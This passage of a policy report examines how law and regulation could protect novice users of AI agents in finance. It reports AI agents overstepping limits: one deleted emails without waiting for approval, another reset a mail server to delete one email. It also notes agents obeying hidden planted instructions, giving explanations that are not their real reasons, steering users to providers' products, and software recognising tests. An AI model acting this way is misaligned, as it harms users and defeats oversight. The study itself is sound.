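An agent can also ask for permission before it acts. This lets a novice stop some mistakes, such as a payment to the wrong person. But someone who doesn't know what a fund should cost will probably approve an overpriced one.

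Requiring permission also protects users only if the agent waits for it. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe a security researcher at Meta who told her agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval. The agent deleted emails without waiting.

### Do users know who protects them?

In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, although a tool built to give financial advice would probably need its authorisation. People who follow a chatbot's advice cannot complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, as clients of a regulated adviser can. A user who wrongly expects compensation may take more risk with an agent's advice.

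*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), an FCA-commissioned study of AI in consumer finance, reports a survey of 5,026 UK adults with bank accounts. Only 40% knew that they would have no formal route to compensation if a general chatbot's financial advice went wrong. The rest either didn't know or believed that some protection existed.

The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* describes a July 2026 survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. The survey found that 44% thought AI-generated financial information was regulated, and 32% expected compensation if it went wrong. Yet 73% knew that AI could be inaccurate. Some people therefore seem to know that the advice may be wrong but not that they would bear the loss.

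Neither survey breaks down answers by financial literacy, so we can't tell whether novices are more often mistaken. Americans may be less trusting. In Consumer Reports' *AI Has Become the Infrastructure of Finance*, 57% of more than 4,000 people said current laws did not protect them from the risks of AI in financial services.

### What a duty of loyalty requires

A fiduciary is a person or company with a legal duty to put someone else's interests first. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, summarise what US law expects of a human agent:

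- **Loyalty:** act only for the client, and take no secret profit.
- **Confidentiality:** use the client's information only as the client allows.
- **Disclosure:** tell the client about facts that matter to the job.
- **Care:** be as competent as other agents doing similar work.
- **Obedience:** follow lawful instructions and stay within them.

An agent who breaks these duties may have to hand back any profit and compensate the client. Clients have to do less under these duties than under disclosure, because the agent must behave well even if nobody checks.

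There is some evidence that such duties improve financial products. In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (2019), Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi compared annuity sales in US states with and without a fiduciary duty for brokers. They estimated that the duty raised risk-adjusted returns by about a quarter of a percentage point a year.

It is unclear whether any such duty covers a general chatbot in the US. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 imposes fiduciary duties on firms paid to advise people about securities, and robo-advisers register under it. The Act exempts ordinary newspapers and magazines. A chatbot that answers questions about one person's savings resembles an adviser more than a newspaper, but its maker sells a general service. Genasci Smith and colleagues also think courts are unlikely to extend the older, judge-made duty of loyalty to AI companies, because that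 duty requires the client to directly control the agent's actions.

They propose that Congress impose the duty on companies that develop or deploy agents, starting with fields such as finance and healthcare. The companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent and get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions. They could not steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that seriously harmed those users, or use the data for other purposes without informed consent. The ban on steering would do the most for novices, since it doesn't depend on them reading or approving anything.

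Someone still has to enforce the duty. If a travel agent's software steered a million users to hotels that cost $40 too much, they would overpay by $40 million in total, but few would notice and hardly any would sue over $40. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore also want companies to report harmful incidents to the FTC.

The FTC has acted against several AI companies, but mostly for exaggerating what their products could do. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, still a discussion draft in August 2026, would have the FTC keep a register of trusted agent providers and would ban agents from benefiting their providers at users' expense.

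A duty of loyalty would also not cover honest mistakes. The Canadian advisers who held expensive funds themselves were arguably loyal to their clients. A duty of care might not have covered their mistakes either, because its standard is based on what other advisers do, and many of them made the same mistakes.

### Are current agents ready for these duties?

Cheong and colleagues argue that they are not, partly because a client usually deals with one identifiable human agent, whereas several companies shape what an AI agent does. One company may train the model, another write its instructions, and others supply its tools. After a bad purchase, the user may be unable to tell which of them caused it.

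They also argue that AI agents can't reliably perform the duties. An agent may follow instructions from its provider that the user never sees, or from a stranger who hid them in a document. The explanation it gives for a choice may not be the real reason. It may be unable to predict what a job will cost, because the computing needed for the same coding task can vary thirtyfold between attempts. One agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. No profession has established what a competent AI agent would have done instead.

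Finally, fear of being sued or losing a licence helps keep human agents honest, but an AI agent has no money, reputation or freedom to lose.

Lawmakers can answer this last objection by making companies liable instead of the software, as Genasci Smith and colleagues propose. A more serious problem is deciding which company is at fault. Cheong and colleagues suggest making companies liable for some kinds of harm without proof of fault, or requiring the company that holds the evidence to show that it wasn't responsible. Either rule would help novices, who would struggle to investigate how a model works.

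The reliability problems may shrink as models improve, and Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that their examples could soon be out of date. But the study of wealth-based steering found that a more capable agent is not necessarily more loyal to its user.

### How UK consumer law assigns responsibility

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority warned in March 2026 that an agent may not be a "faithful servant". Its report, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), describes how agents could steer people towards products that earn a company more but suit the customer less well. Personalisation could make the steering harder to see.

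Consumer law already provides some protection. According to *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, a business is responsible for its AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. A customer with a complaint therefore doesn't have to work out which company in the supply chain made the mistake. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

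But the law mainly prohibits misleading, manipulating or pressuring customers. It doesn't generally require a business to find them the best deal, so an agent could honestly recommend a mediocre product without breaking the law.

### Suggestions for groups of similar customers

Strict rules on advice can leave people without help. The FCA's *Supporting consumers' pensions and investment decisions* (2025) estimates that about 23 million UK consumers get too little advice or guidance. Many can't afford full advice, and firms avoid giving specific help in case it legally counts as advice.

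Since 6 April 2026, authorised firms have been able to offer "targeted support". A firm defines a group of customers with similar needs and prepares a suggestion that suits the group. For example, a bank might suggest a diversified fund to customers who have held more than £10,000 in cash for years and have no expensive debts.

The firm must label the suggestion as targeted support, explain its limits and tell customers which shared characteristics it relies on. It must also check regularly how the service is working, but it has no continuing duty to check whether the suggestion still suits each person. The FCA dropped a proposal to require firms to make sure customers understood how the firms earned money from the service.

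Group suggestions may lose little by being simple, as the simulations of target-date funds suggested. Getting people to act on them may be harder, as it was for the German brokerage. The FCA expects firms to be able to offer targeted support to at least 18 million people within a decade, though some may not take it up. The regulator plans to review uptake within two years of opening applications in March 2026.

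Under the rules, a firm giving targeted support must not consider a customer's circumstances in as much detail as a full adviser would, but an unregulated chatbot can use everything the customer tells it. Mills reports that one in five people who use AI for personal finance have uploaded personal data or documents such as bank statements.

Mills recommends that the FCA review general chatbots' role in finance within three to six months of July 2026. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the FCA will do so. The FCA's review could lead to new guidance, a request that the government change what the FCA regulates, or no change.

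### Standards and outside testing

A product standard requires almost no effort from users if every product has to meet it. The US consumer group Consumer Reports has published one for AI in finance, which covers manipulation, unexplained decisions and conflicts of interest. Its criteria include reporting serious failures to regulators and keeping records that non-technical examiners can understand. The standard is voluntary, so a novice would still have to find out which products met it.

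Outside testers can find problems that no single user could. A person who receives one flight recommendation can't tell whether a richer customer would have been offered a different one, but researchers can run the same request thousands of times. A regulator could also use tests like those of Wu and colleagues to keep models that promote payday lenders away from people in debt.

A single test is not enough, however. The standard's creators argue in Open Banker, a financial policy newsletter, that tests fail when testers run them once, under artificial conditions, on software that can recognise a test. Companies can also change a product after it passes, for instance by rewriting its instructions, as Baldinger's platform did. Testers would need to repeat their checks on the product people actually use, including its instructions and any sponsor payments.

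### What would an approved default agent look like?

A regulator could go further and approve agents that banks or employers provide to people who don't choose one. One model is the US rules that protect employers who carefully choose default investments.

An approved agent would probably have a narrow job, such as moving idle cash to a better savings account or keeping a pension diversified. It could charge a low fee, earn nothing from the products it chose, and be limited in how much money it could move at once. The safeguards the CMA suggests for a personal finance agent would also be suitable, and include confirmation of risky actions, detailed records, and clear liability if the agent exceeds its instructions.

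Mills proposes a free public-interest AI service for questions about debt, pensions and savings. The government-backed Money and Pensions Service could run it, with the FCA bringing the partners together. But the service would provide information and guidance rather than act for people, and they would have to seek it out. Mills also recommends standards for identifying agents and limiting what they may do, but says the FCA's AI Lab should not become a body that certifies models.

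The choice of agent could go wrong. An employer might pick the agent that comes cheaply with its payroll software. A bank might favour an agent that keeps customers' money at the bank. A regulator has less reason to favour a product, but might be slow to replace an outdated one. If nobody chooses deliberately, many people will use whatever assistant comes with their phone.

The cost of a wrong choice depends on what people would have done otherwise. Suppose a default agent invests £5,000 for each of five million people, in funds that earn 4.5% a year after fees when similar funds would have earned 5%. In the first year, each person earns £25 less, or £125 million less in total. After 20 years, each has about £1,200 less than with the better funds. But someone who would have left the money in an account paying 2% still has about £4,600 more, though they took investment risk to get it.

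A dangerous agent would do far more damage, and making it the default would spread that damage widely. Mills warns that a fault in a widely used model could affect many firms before any of them noticed more than a small change. If agents moved everyone's savings at once, banks might also have to change their prices. However, a company can correct software for all its users in a day, much faster than anyone could retrain thousands of Canadian advisers. Allowing several approved agents would limit the damage from one failure, unless they all relied on the same model.

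### What protection costs

Companies usually pass some of the cost of rules on to customers, and those with small accounts can least afford it. The limit on the skim in the opening example would save a novice with £5,000 about £32 a year. The novice would still come out ahead if the company passed on £20 per customer in compliance costs, but would lose money if it passed on £40. A company that couldn't charge that much might turn small customers away, and they would avoid the skim but lose the benefits of delegating.

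This objection is stronger against rules that require work for each customer, such as a full review of their finances. A £5 million testing programme costs only 50p per user for an agent with ten million users. But it would cost £500 per user for a start-up with 10,000, so requiring one could protect large companies from competition. The CMA opposes sweeping AI regulation for the UK, partly because it could discourage innovation.

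Rules that help novices can also hinder experienced investors, who may want to hold an unusual portfolio, let an agent trade without asking, or move a large sum quickly. A regulator could apply strict limits by default and let experts remove them. But companies that earn more from unrestricted accounts would have a reason to encourage everyone to opt out, and overconfident novices might be among the first to agree. Requiring a knowledge test would stop some of them, but a novice could ask a chatbot for the answers.
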